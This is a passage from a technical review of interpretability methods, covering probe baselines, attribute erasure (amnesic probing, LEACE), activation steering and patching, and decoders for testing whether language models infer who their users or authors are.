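| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe lies within the floor's 95% interval, and every control probe lies below the floor itself. The floor is about as high when the classifier is given only the user's messages, so the cues are in what the role-played users wrote, not just in the chatbot's replies.

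Gender leaves the most room for improvement. With a ceiling of 1, the reading probe recovers

$$\frac{0.94 - 0.92}{1 - 0.92} = 0.25$$

of the headroom, or 0.27 according to Garg, who used unrounded figures. A quarter sounds like a respectable share, but it corresponds to two extra conversations in every hundred. It is also very unstable. If the true floor is 0.89, the bottom of its interval, the probe recovers 45% of the headroom. If the true floor is 0.94, the probe recovers nothing. Garg therefore recommends comparing the raw accuracies when the headroom is this small.

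A ceiling of 1 is probably too high as well, since it assumes that a perfect reader could always identify the user's assigned gender. When GPT-4 classified the finished conversations, its labels matched the assigned gender in 93% of cases and the assigned age in 88%. The word-counting classifier reached 98% for age, probably because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples of how GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat portray each age group, while GPT-4 had only general information about those groups.

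Garg tested whether the cues depend on the model that wrote the conversations by training the word-count classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and testing it on Llama-2-Chat's. The floor fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 (last column of the table). Garg concludes that part of the cue is the generating model's style rather than the attribute.

The figures support this for socioeconomic status and age. On Llama-2-Chat's conversations, word-count classifiers score 0.97 for status and 0.93 for age when trained on that model's conversations, but only 0.90 and 0.88 when trained on GPT-3.5's. For gender, the scores are 0.77 and 0.76, so it makes little difference which model wrote the training examples. Llama-2-Chat's conversations apparently reveal gender less clearly.

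Training on one generator's conversations and testing on another's also lowers the floor, which gives probes some of the room to exceed it that the original data lacked. If probes trained to predict gender from activations on GPT-3.5's conversations scored 0.93 on Llama-2-Chat's, they would be well above the floor of 0.76. But the published accuracies can't be compared with this lower floor, because they come from probes trained on both generators together.

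As Garg stresses, none of this shows that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model. Even if the model had an excellent estimate of each user and the probes were reading it, word counts would still match the probes on these conversations, because the users display their attributes so openly.

A probe trained on activations can score below the floor even when the activations add information, because they may have lost some of the wording while gaining something the word counts lack. Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, accounts for this by training one probe on a baseline, such as the word counts, and another on the baseline and the activations together. If the second probe is more accurate, the activations have added information that the first probe couldn't get from the baseline.

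Garg applied it to Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. The restricted description recorded who had placed each disc but ignored the colour changes. When the probe had to label discs as black or white, adding the activations didn't improve accuracy. When it had to label the same discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, adding them raised accuracy by 0.18. So a linear probe can miss information that the network certainly has if the researcher describes it in the wrong terms. An "adult" or "older adult" label could have the same problem if a model groups its users differently.

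### When probes beat the wording

Some probes clearly outperform baselines that use only the text. In one of Garg's other re-analyses, the letters in a place's name explained 61% of the variation in its location on the world map, while probes on two Llama-2 models explained 88% and 91%. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts detected toxic text with a score of 0.904 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a method based on activations scored 0.952.

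Robbani's study of demographic identities in Mistral-7B includes a comparable check. Groups with similar names tend to hold similar opinions, so the model's arrangement of the groups might have reflected only the similarity of words such as "Democrat" and "Hindu". Word similarity alone correlated with real differences in opinion at 0.21 to 0.64, depending on the type of group. After Robbani controlled for word similarity, the arrangement in one component of the model still correlated with those differences at 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six types.

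The sceptic's standard is therefore demanding but possible to meet, and some researchers routinely apply it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe's result as evidence about the model's internals only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline computed from the text.

Beating word counts still wouldn't establish that a model infers an author. The probes for places succeeded because Llama-2 had learned where cities are, which nobody could work out from a few thousand labelled names. A language model has also learned which bands were popular in 1974. If a user mentions one of these bands and it never appears in the conversations used to train the classifiers, the word counter has no weight for its name. The model's activation may still resemble its activations for other things that older people mention, and a probe could predict "older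 adult" from that resemblance. The probe would then beat the word counter because of what the model has learned about words, without any estimate of who is writing.

A researcher can address this by comparing the probe with a stronger baseline. *Represented but misread* and *From Encoding to Generation* both include a baseline probe on the model's input vectors, which contain what the model has learned about each word on its own. Garg recommends reporting a series of baselines, each using a richer description of the text than the last. If a probe beats even a baseline that includes the model's knowledge of single words and short phrases, it must be using how the text fits together, such as who owns the car in Viégas and Wattenberg's sentences about a Rolls-Royce.

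### Changing a property and keeping its surroundings

Another way to expose a probe that relies on context is to change the property and leave the context alone. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) did this with the grammatical gender of Spanish nouns in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*. Grammatical gender belongs to the word, not the writer, but the experiment shows how much ordinary test data can overstate a probe's ability to detect a property.

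Their program takes a real sentence such as "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") and switches the noun to its feminine form. It then corrects the words that must agree with the noun, which gives "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". It changes nothing else, even if the result is strange, so it turns a sentence about a woman who gave birth to six babies into one about a man who did.

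Amini and colleagues trained probes to predict the noun's gender from an activation that summarises the whole sentence. The probes were right more than 90% of the time on the original sentences, but accuracy fell to around 60% when the researchers added the altered sentences to the test data. If each original sentence has one altered partner, and the probes still got 90% of the originals right, they got only about 30% of the altered sentences right. That is worse than guessing, so the probes usually kept predicting the noun's original gender. New probes trained on data that included altered sentences did considerably better, but remained well short of the original accuracy.

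Amini and colleagues attribute the drop to misleading correlations, such as the one between giving birth and feminine nouns. The program's mistakes are too few to explain a drop of 30 points. A native speaker accepted 76% of a sample of its gender changes, so faulty sentences would make up only about 12% of the enlarged test set.

The imbalance in the data may matter more. In the training and development sets of the larger sentence collection, 1,029 of the 1,232 nouns were masculine. A probe that always answered "masculine" would score 84% on those sentences, but 50% once every sentence was paired with an altered version. Some of the drop could therefore reflect the probes' bias toward the more common answer rather than their use of context.

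The method doesn't carry over directly to authors. Spanish marks a noun's gender in the sentence, so changing the gender changes the text, but an author's age is a fact outside the text. If a seventeen-year-old and a seventy-year-old type the same sentence, the model computes the same activations for both. An experimenter can change only the evidence about the author, and rewriting a message to sound older also changes the wording that the sceptic thinks the probe detects. The most informative texts are those where the usual cues suggest one kind of author and other evidence in the text correctly points to another.

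### Data for a fair test

A fair test of author attributes would use writing by real people whose ages are on record and who were not trying to show their age. Most existing data do not meet this standard. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) notes that the closest earlier studies used scraped or synthetic text, with attributes reported by the writers or guessed by a model. The 2026 study instead used recorded ages and writing that goes against stereotype. It examined the answers of six frontier models rather than their activations, but the same kind of writing would also be suitable for testing a probe.

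All the writers should also respond to the same prompts. If the older writers discuss pensions and the younger ones discuss exams, the topic reveals their age. Topic can even be a strong clue to an author's identity. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Claude Opus 5.5 could name a co-author of about half the papers from their titles and abstracts alone.

*Represented but misread*, a study of whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, shows how much care this sort of matching takes. For the chat messages, the AI models wrote about the same topics as the students who supplied the human messages, and the study cut every message to its first 25 words so that length would not matter. It also kept each original and all the texts based on it together when dividing the data for training and testing, so that no probe could do well by recognising a topic. Word counts still separated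 human from AI texts well, so even researchers who match their texts carefully have to measure the floor that word counts set.

The test should include whole groups of writers who are absent from the probe's training data, and some of them should write unlike most people who share the attribute being tested. Suppose a word-counting classifier learns from typical writers and correctly classifies 85% of new typical writers but only 20% of untypical ones, because it mistakes, for example, a seventy-year-old who writes about video games for a teenager. A probe that relies on the same cues will make the same mistakes. If a probe trained on the same typical writers correctly classifies 70% of the untypical ones, it must be using evidence that the word counts miss.

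That result is possible only if the texts contain such evidence. If the seventy-year-old writes exactly as a teenager would, neither a human reader nor a model that was excellent at inferring authors could tell the difference. Skilled human readers or a strong language model should therefore guess the ages from the same texts, to estimate the highest achievable accuracy. If they can't beat the word counts either, the texts probably contain too little evidence beyond those counts for a probe's accuracy to support or undermine the claim that a model infers a text's author.

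## Evidence from erasing an attribute

One way to test whether a model uses an attribute that a probe can decode is to erase the attribute and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Probing alone can't show this, even when the probe beats every baseline. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a procedure in *Amnesic Probing* and tested it on grammar. No published study seems to have erased an author's age, gender or education from a text-generating model and measured how much worse it predicts the author's words. The grammar experiments are still useful because they show how easily an erasure can mislead.

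### How amnesic probing works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations at one layer.
2. Project the activations so that this probe can no longer tell the labels apart.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and project again. Repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the resulting activations to the rest of the model and measure how its word predictions change.

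Steps 1 to 3 are a method called iterative nullspace projection. If the probe has one row of weights per label, stacked in a matrix $W$, each round computes

$$h' = (I - W^{+}W)\,h$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$. The product $Wh'$ is then zero for every text. With a single row of weights, this is the same erasure formula as for a two-way property such as "older adult or not". With 41 labels, each round can remove up to 41 directions.

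Almost any damage to a model's activations will make its predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. In one, they remove the same number of directions at random. If that does as much harm, the experiment gives no evidence that the model used the property. In the other, they attach a short list of numbers representing the true label to each projected activation, retrain only the part of the model that follows, and check whether accuracy recovers. If the projection removed much more than the label, restoring the label alone shouldn't be enough to recover the accuracy.

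### Six grammatical properties in BERT

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT. In their main experiment, BERT received the whole sentence, including the word it had to output, so it was right 94% of the time before any removal. The figures below are percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, true label restored |
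|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

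A probe could find phrase boundaries far better than guessing, yet removing that information did no harm. When BERT had to fill in a hidden word instead, it was right about 58% of the time, and the removal lowered its accuracy by only 0.8 and 1.5 points. These are clear cases of information that a layer holds but the rest of the model hardly uses.

Elazar and colleagues also report almost no rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage done by removing it (p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are only six properties and raw accuracy overstates how well the named-entity probe does, since guessing the most common label already scores 86%. Subtracting each property's guessing score from its probe accuracy raises the rank correlation with damage to 0.77. Ranking the properties by damage also gives the same order as ranking them by the number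 of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that removing different numbers of directions makes it hard to compare the importance of different properties.

The kind of mistake BERT made is more persuasive. After the researchers removed coarse part of speech in the hidden-word version, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Harding's test for use requires this specific kind of error.

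### How erasing age can damage topic

Suppose a model stores how old a writer sounds along a direction $a$, and how much a post is about gardening along a direction $t$. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6 because the older bloggers in the training data wrote more about gardening. Erasing $a$ changes $t$ to

$$t' = t - 0.6\,a, \qquad \lVert t' \rVert = \sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 0.8$$

If a later layer still reads gardening by taking the dot product with the original $t$, it now gets $t \cdot t' = 0.64$ instead of 1. A model that used the topic and ignored age would therefore become worse at predicting words such as "compost", and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model had used age.

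Removing a random direction wouldn't reveal the mistake. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $t$, so removing it leaves $t$ at 0.9999 of its length. Restoring the label is a better check, because a blogger's age is little help in predicting whether a given post is about gardening. But this control is also imperfect, because the retrained layer can gain something as well as recover what it lost. With coarse part of speech restored, BERT scored 97%, above its original 94%.

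In the gardening example, the model's own directions overlap. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that erasure can cause the same damage when the model keeps the two properties entirely separate. The fault then lies in how the probe learns. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 for every tweet by a woman and −1 for every tweet by a man, so a probe needs nothing else to be right every time. A second number, for topic, happens to be +0.75 for the women's tweets and −0.75 for the men's. Many classifiers favour the largest margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Using gender alone gives a margin of 1. Giving gender a weight of 0.8 and topic a weight of 0.6 gives

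$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 1.25$$

The probe therefore learns a slanted direction even though the slant can't improve its accuracy. That direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the topic direction, so erasing it again leaves the topic direction with length 0.8. The proof requires gender and topic to be correlated only among the examples closest to the boundary.

Kumar and colleagues then tested this on classifiers built from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. In two of their tests, they erased the writer's gender from a classifier that judged whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the writer's race from one that judged sentiment. They had trained each classifier only on tweets from one gender or one race, so it could not learn to use the attribute, and erasing the attribute should have changed nothing. But whenever the attribute and the task were correlated in the data used for the erasure,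 repeated projection cut the classifier's accuracy to below 60%, where chance is 50%.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would falsely indicate that these classifiers used the author's gender or race. The gardening example shows that correlated features can still cause this error even if, as Elazar and colleagues could answer, a drop counts only when it exceeds the drop from random directions.

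### Erasing with far fewer directions

Part of the damage comes from how many directions iterative projection removes. *LEACE* (2023) proves that removing so many is unnecessary. Linear probes do no better than a constant guess, in average loss, exactly when every group has the same average activation. An experimenter can therefore equalise the averages directly, without training probes.

For two groups, let $\delta$ be the difference between their average activations. The simplest method, mean projection, removes whatever lies along $\delta$:

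$$h' = h - \frac{\delta \cdot h}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}\,\delta$$

The method called LEACE also subtracts a multiple of $\delta$, but takes account of how the numbers in the activation vary together:

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over all texts and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Of all linear edits that equalise the averages, including those that add a constant, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. Each method removes only one direction for a two-way attribute.

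Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each removal and, in brackets, its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Its accuracy before any removal was again 94%.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
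|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For two of the three properties, removing the property with iterative projection did less harm than removing random directions, so those two experiments no longer supported the claim that BERT uses the property. With mean projection and LEACE, removing the property always did more harm than removing random directions, which restored that support.

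The effects were also much smaller with LEACE. Erasing grammatical relations caused an 87-point drop in the original experiment but only a 7-point drop with LEACE. Both methods reduce a linear probe to roughly chance accuracy, so most of the original drop must have come from other information that the projection removed.

Neither newer method solves the problem of correlated features. In the tweet example, the difference between the average activations of women's and men's tweets is $(2, 1.5)$, the same slanted direction the probe learned. If older bloggers write more about gardening, equalising the average activations of older and younger bloggers also removes the average difference in gardening. To avoid this, the experimenter has to fit the eraser on older and younger writers who write about the same things.

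The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts it with a stricter condition that must hold within each category of the task. For example, older and younger bloggers could have the same average activation overall but differ in one direction on gardening posts and in the opposite direction on sports posts. A model that treats the two kinds of post differently could still use age.

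### Checking what an erasure did

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two measures. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the property it targets. Selectivity is how little it changes other properties (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for a different quantity). Both rely on validation probes, which the researchers train separately on data where the properties are uncorrelated. For the removal of a property with $k$ possible values,

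$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\, d(\hat{P}, U)$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the validation probe's output after the removal, $U$ gives every value the same probability, and $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If the probe still gives 0.9 to "older" and 0.1 to "younger", $d$ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2. Selectivity similarly compares a validation probe's output for some other property before and after the intervention.

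Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy" and not with "keys". In the last layer, iterative projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same probes but pushes the activation towards the opposite value, such as from singular to plural, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Methods that changed a property to another value were more complete than those that removed it. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE or mean projection.

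They suggest that removal may score badly because it produces activations that don't occur naturally. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on an activation without number, and their output may not reliably show what information remains. This problem should be less serious for author attributes. A single line of algebra contains almost no evidence of its writer's age, so activations that favour no age group already occur. On the Bayesian view, a good erasure would return the posterior over authors to the prior, which is the distribution a model should have before it reads anything.

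### When nothing happens, and when too much does

If erasing an attribute changes nothing, the model may still have used it in an earlier layer. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did little, but in the hidden-word experiments removing them from layers 5 to 7 had more effect. The model may also compute the attribute again after it is erased. When BERT received the whole sentence and Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes for it on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. A transformer can draw on earlier words too, so erasing a writer's age at one position leaves any evidence of it at earlier positions.

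Linear methods also miss information stored in other forms. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports attempts to switch gender in the activations of Llama-2-7B. Before any change, newly trained probes recovered the original gender with 78% accuracy. After edits by three simpler methods, new probes recovered it with 89% to 99% accuracy, so the edits made the original gender easier to detect. After edits by the paper's own nonlinear method, accuracy was still 63%.

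An eraser may not work on new kinds of text either. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) fitted LEACE on twelve languages to remove language identity from a model's activations. The eraser worked on those languages, but a classifier could still identify six others, including German and Swahili, almost perfectly. An eraser fitted on bloggers' text might similarly leave letter-writers' ages decodable.

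A large effect can be just as misleading. In *LEACE*, the researchers erased part of speech from every layer of text-generating models, working from the first layer to the last and fitting each eraser on activations that the earlier erasers had already changed. This raised LLaMA-7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method, SAL, raised it to 3.24. An experimenter who had used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

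LEACE did more damage to another model, Pythia-6.9B, raising its loss from 0.64 to 3.57. Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone would have given a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only its information about parts of speech should not do worse than that, so the erasure must have disrupted other processing too.

Researchers can sometimes trace such disruption by probing for other properties after the erasure. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), erasing acoustic information from the speech model Qwen2-Audio lowered its accuracy even on tasks that needed only the words. A further check showed that the erasure had damaged the model's representation of the text.

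### Attempts that come close to erasing an author

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran the closest experiment to date, on users of chat models. They wrote matched conversations that did or did not contain a demographic cue, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or of playground games, and then asked the model to recommend five films. The average difference between the activations for the two versions gave them a direction for race, gender or age. They removed that direction while three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote their recommendations:

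$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

In Mistral-7B, removing the gender direction lowered the share of films associated with the user's gender by 17 percentage points and left the share associated with race almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction lowered the share of race-associated films by 9 to 13 points, depending on the other cues in the conversation, while a random direction had almost no effect. But across 18 combinations of model, attribute and context, the targeted share fell significantly in seven, and the other attribute's share stayed the same in only three of those seven.

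The Qwen3-8B figures come from a strength of $\alpha = 5$, but only $\alpha = 1$ erases the activation's component along the direction. At $\alpha = 5$, the component becomes $1 - 5 = -4$ times its original value, so the intervention reversed the cue and made it four times as strong. The results show that something along these directions affects the recommendations, but not how much removing it would change them.

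Yan and colleagues caution that a mention of Kwanzaa might lead to particular films because of the topic, without the model inferring anything about the user's race. Their design can't separate these two explanations. They also did not check whether a probe could still decode the attribute after the intervention.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports how perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, changed after researchers disabled a model's demographic features. But they used GPT-2 to score the formatting of the altered model's output, and did not test how well the altered model predicted anyone's writing.

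In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to judge whether the same people wrote two passages. The models all started from the same network and learned from the same data, but one compared passages by averaging each passage's activations, while others compared them token by token. The token-by-token models found about four times as many matching passages among their top 20 guesses as the averaging model did (49% against 12%). Yet probes for word length, punctuation and other features of style were equally accurate in all of them, and in a model never trained on authorship. The accuracy of the probes therefore did not explain which models could use these features.

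Their intervention swapped activations rather than erasing an attribute. They took a passage by the wrong authors, replaced its activations at one layer with those of a passage by the right authors, and checked whether the model now preferred it. The swap began to work reliably at layer 10 in the averaging model and at layers 15 and 16 in the others. These figures are hard to interpret because later layers compute everything from the activations they receive, so a complete swap should work at any layer. The swap also transfers the passage's content, so it doesn't isolate style.

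### The missing experiment

A proper test would use a base model and texts on the same subjects by writers of known age. The experimenter would fit LEACE for age at every layer on some of the writers, as in the part-of-speech experiment. She would then check on the remaining writers that neither linear nor nonlinear probes could still decode age, and that probes for topic and formality worked as well as before. She would also measure how much the erasure raised the model's next-word loss on these writers' texts. For comparison, she could fit a second eraser to ages assigned to the writers at random.

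Erasing an author attribute probably does affect a model's predictions. In *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (2020), telling a language model a writer's age, gender, location or religion improved its predictions, with age and gender helping most. But the effect on average loss could be tiny. In the earlier example with two types of writer, seeing "colour" raised the probability of "lorry" from 0.0055 to 0.0082. Erasing the writer's type would undo this and raise the loss by $\log_2(0.0082/0.0055) \approx 0.58$ bits whenever "lorry" came next. "Lorry" comes next less than 1% of the time, and the erasure very slightly lowers the loss for every other word. If the experimenter tracks only whether the next word is "lorry", the loss rises by about 0.0008 bits per word on average. Erasing part of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its loss per byte by more than a thousand times that amount.

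The experimenter should therefore choose in advance words that older and younger writers use at different rates on the same subject, and measure the loss on those words. If the model uses age, erasing age should move its probabilities for these words towards their averages over all ages. The probability of "lorry", for example, would move back towards 0.0055. This would be evidence that the model uses age, but not yet that it infers a latent author. If the loss rose just as much on a page of algebra, the eraser would probably have damaged something other than age.

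## What steering an inferred-user direction shows

Steering pushes a model's activations towards a chosen value of an attribute instead of erasing the attribute. Researchers who steer a chatbot's activations towards a different kind of user, as Chen and colleagues did with Llama-2-Chat, often conclude that the chatbot's answers depend on what it infers about the user.

### From a changed reply to a belief about the user

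Suppose a researcher adds an "older adult" direction to a chatbot's activations while it answers a question about getting fit, and the chatbot recommends gentle walks rather than sprints. Adding the direction can change the advice, but the chatbot may not rely on that direction without the intervention. Its activations might hardly vary along the direction from one user to the next, or its later layers might normally get information about age from somewhere else.

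The changed advice also doesn't show what the direction represents. If the older users in the researcher's data complained more about sore knees and wrote more formally, a direction that separates them from younger users will partly track joint pain and formality. Adding a joint-pain direction to the activations would also make the exercise advice gentler. Steering harder can't distinguish these explanations, because the advice would change more under any of them.

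In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) describe the user's inferred background as a causal mediator. Cues in the prompt lead the model to infer this background, which then affects the reply. They treat it as something researchers can't set directly, so they estimate its effect indirectly. Steering is an attempt to set the mediator directly, and it works only if the chosen direction is that mediator. A cue can also affect the reply without changing the inferred background, as when "my grandson" only introduces the topic of family.

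### Effects through a dormant pathway

Even a direction that carries the right information and has the right effect can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs and copy activations from one run into the other. To patch a single direction $v$ of length 1, they copy only the part of the activation that lies along it:

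$$h' = h + \big(v \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h)\big)\, v$$

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden numbers. Let the input $x$ be 1 for an older user and 0 for a younger one. The network computes

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so its output $y$ equals $x$. The number $h_1$ varies with age, but the output ignores it. The number $h_2$ would affect the output, but it is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. In normal running, all the information about age reaches the output through $h_3$.

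The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves out $h_3$. Patching along $v$ from an older user into a younger one changes the activation from $(0, 0, 0)$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. This switches the network's output from 0 ("younger") to 1 ("older") through a pathway it never otherwise uses. Copying all of $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead gives $(1, 0, 0)$ and an output of 0, so patching only their component along $v$ has an effect that patching both in full doesn't.

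Something similar happens in real language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which a model had to choose between two names. Patching one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's whole output increased it slightly, by 8%. This comparison is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't settle whether a direction is genuine, because one that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* also notes that Wu and colleagues argue in a reply that such effects can still be meaningful.

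Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of $v$ that doesn't affect the output and patching again. In the example, this leaves only $h_2$, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears, which exposes the illusion. They also suggest checking how much ordinary examples vary along each part of the direction.

Steering can activate a dormant pathway more easily than patching can, because adding $\alpha v$ changes $h_2$ regardless of its value in the other run, provided $v$ has a component along $h_2$. This risk depends on how the direction was obtained. In the example, the difference between the average activations of older and younger users is $(1, 0, 1)$, which has no component along $h_2$ because $h_2$ never varies. A direction trained to change the output may have one, because training selects for the effect on the output, regardless of which pathway produces it.

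### Revealed beliefs

To tell whether steering has changed a model's belief about its user, researchers need to measure that belief rather than the user's true age or gender, which the model may have guessed wrong. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Transluce, uses what it calls revealed beliefs. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model that answers in euros has apparently assumed that the user lives in France.

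The researchers collect these assumptions about the user by adding follow-up questions to a conversation. To test for nationality, for example, one question asks where to renew a driving licence. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which value of the attribute, if any, each answer assumes. The average of these judgements is the revealed belief.

Choi and colleagues then set two requirements for any method of reading the user model from activations. The first, consistency, is that the reading should match the revealed belief. The second, control, is that if researchers edit the activations so that the reading changes from "female" to "male", the model's answers should change in the same way. They acknowledge that passing both tests doesn't single out the model's "true" representation, which may not be well defined.

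Their reader is a LatentQA decoder, a type that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced. It is a copy of the chat model, trained further to answer questions in words about activations that replace some of its input. Choi and colleagues trained decoders for two sizes of Llama 3.1 on examples covering 74 attributes. In a typical example, the developer's instructions state that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat. The decoder receives only the activations from the user's question, which doesn't mention exercise. So when the decoder answers correctly, the model must have carried the information forward from the instructions, although the model didn't have to infer it.

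For real conversations, the researchers used PRISM, a dataset of chats between language models and people who also filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder for the 8-billion-parameter model identified the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on users' true genders. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the decoder identified true gender 47% of the time, compared with at most 26% for direct questions.

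The 73% suggests that the decoder picks up the model's own guesses, including wrong ones. But the decoder could also be making its own guesses, as the describing model in Anthropic's method could. The decoder started as a copy of the chat model, so it has probably learned the same stereotypes. The two models could then agree on "male" for a user who had asked about car engines, even if the chat model had assumed nothing about gender before the follow-up question.

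Revealed beliefs also depend on the question. When the researchers asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. The only two requests they found that didn't heavily favour one gender were for a Wikipedia-style information box and for an obituary. They kept only the conversations in which both requests gave the same gender. For the larger model, and for attributes other than gender, they found no suitable questions for these conversations. The 73% therefore covers conversations in which the model's guesses about gender were already fairly stable.

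### Reading from one layer and steering through all of them

Choi and colleagues used the decoder to steer the smaller model. They had another language model, GPT-5.1, write ten question-and-answer pairs with the desired answer, for example that the user is from Lebanon. They then adjusted the activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder more likely to give that answer, and put the adjusted activations back into the chat model.

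A decoder that read only layer 15 was about as accurate as one that read every layer, but it was much worse for steering. Edits made through the layer-15 decoder switched its own prediction to the target almost at once but changed the chat model's answers far less. Edits made through the all-layer decoder changed the chat model's answers for most of the value pairs tested.

Other versions of the decoder confirm that accurate reading doesn't guarantee control. One that read each layer's attention keys and values, the numbers the model uses to draw on earlier words when processing later ones, was roughly as accurate as the others but couldn't steer the model. Another, trained on Pan and colleagues' more general data, read some of the test conversations almost perfectly but steered worse. Training on unfiltered examples made the readings less accurate but left control almost unchanged.

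There are at least two possible reasons for the single-layer failure. Changing layer 15 leaves the original evidence intact in the layers below it, and a transformer can still use that evidence while writing its reply. The adjustments may also have relied on quirks of the decoder that the chat model doesn't share. The success of the all-layer edits is ambiguous too, because they changed many times more numbers. This gave the optimisation many more ways to force the desired answer, including ways the model doesn't normally use.

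The control tests also measured a narrow outcome. The users described themselves in stereotyped terms and then asked for an information box. For gender, the outcome was the probability of the word after "gender =". The results show that the edits changed how the model fills in a form about the user, but not that the edits changed its advice.

Choi and colleagues also tested the decoder on a different kind of intervention. They found small sets of neurons that contributed to the answers "France", "India" and "South Korea" (14, 26 and 8 neurons), and amplified them while the model read the user's message. The country field could then say "France" for a user who had mentioned a daily bowl of kimchi stew. The decoder's readings followed the change, although it had never been trained on such interventions. This makes the decoder less likely to be relying on quirks of its own. But neurons that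 represent France as a topic could have the same effect as neurons that represent a French user.

### Belief Self-Distillation

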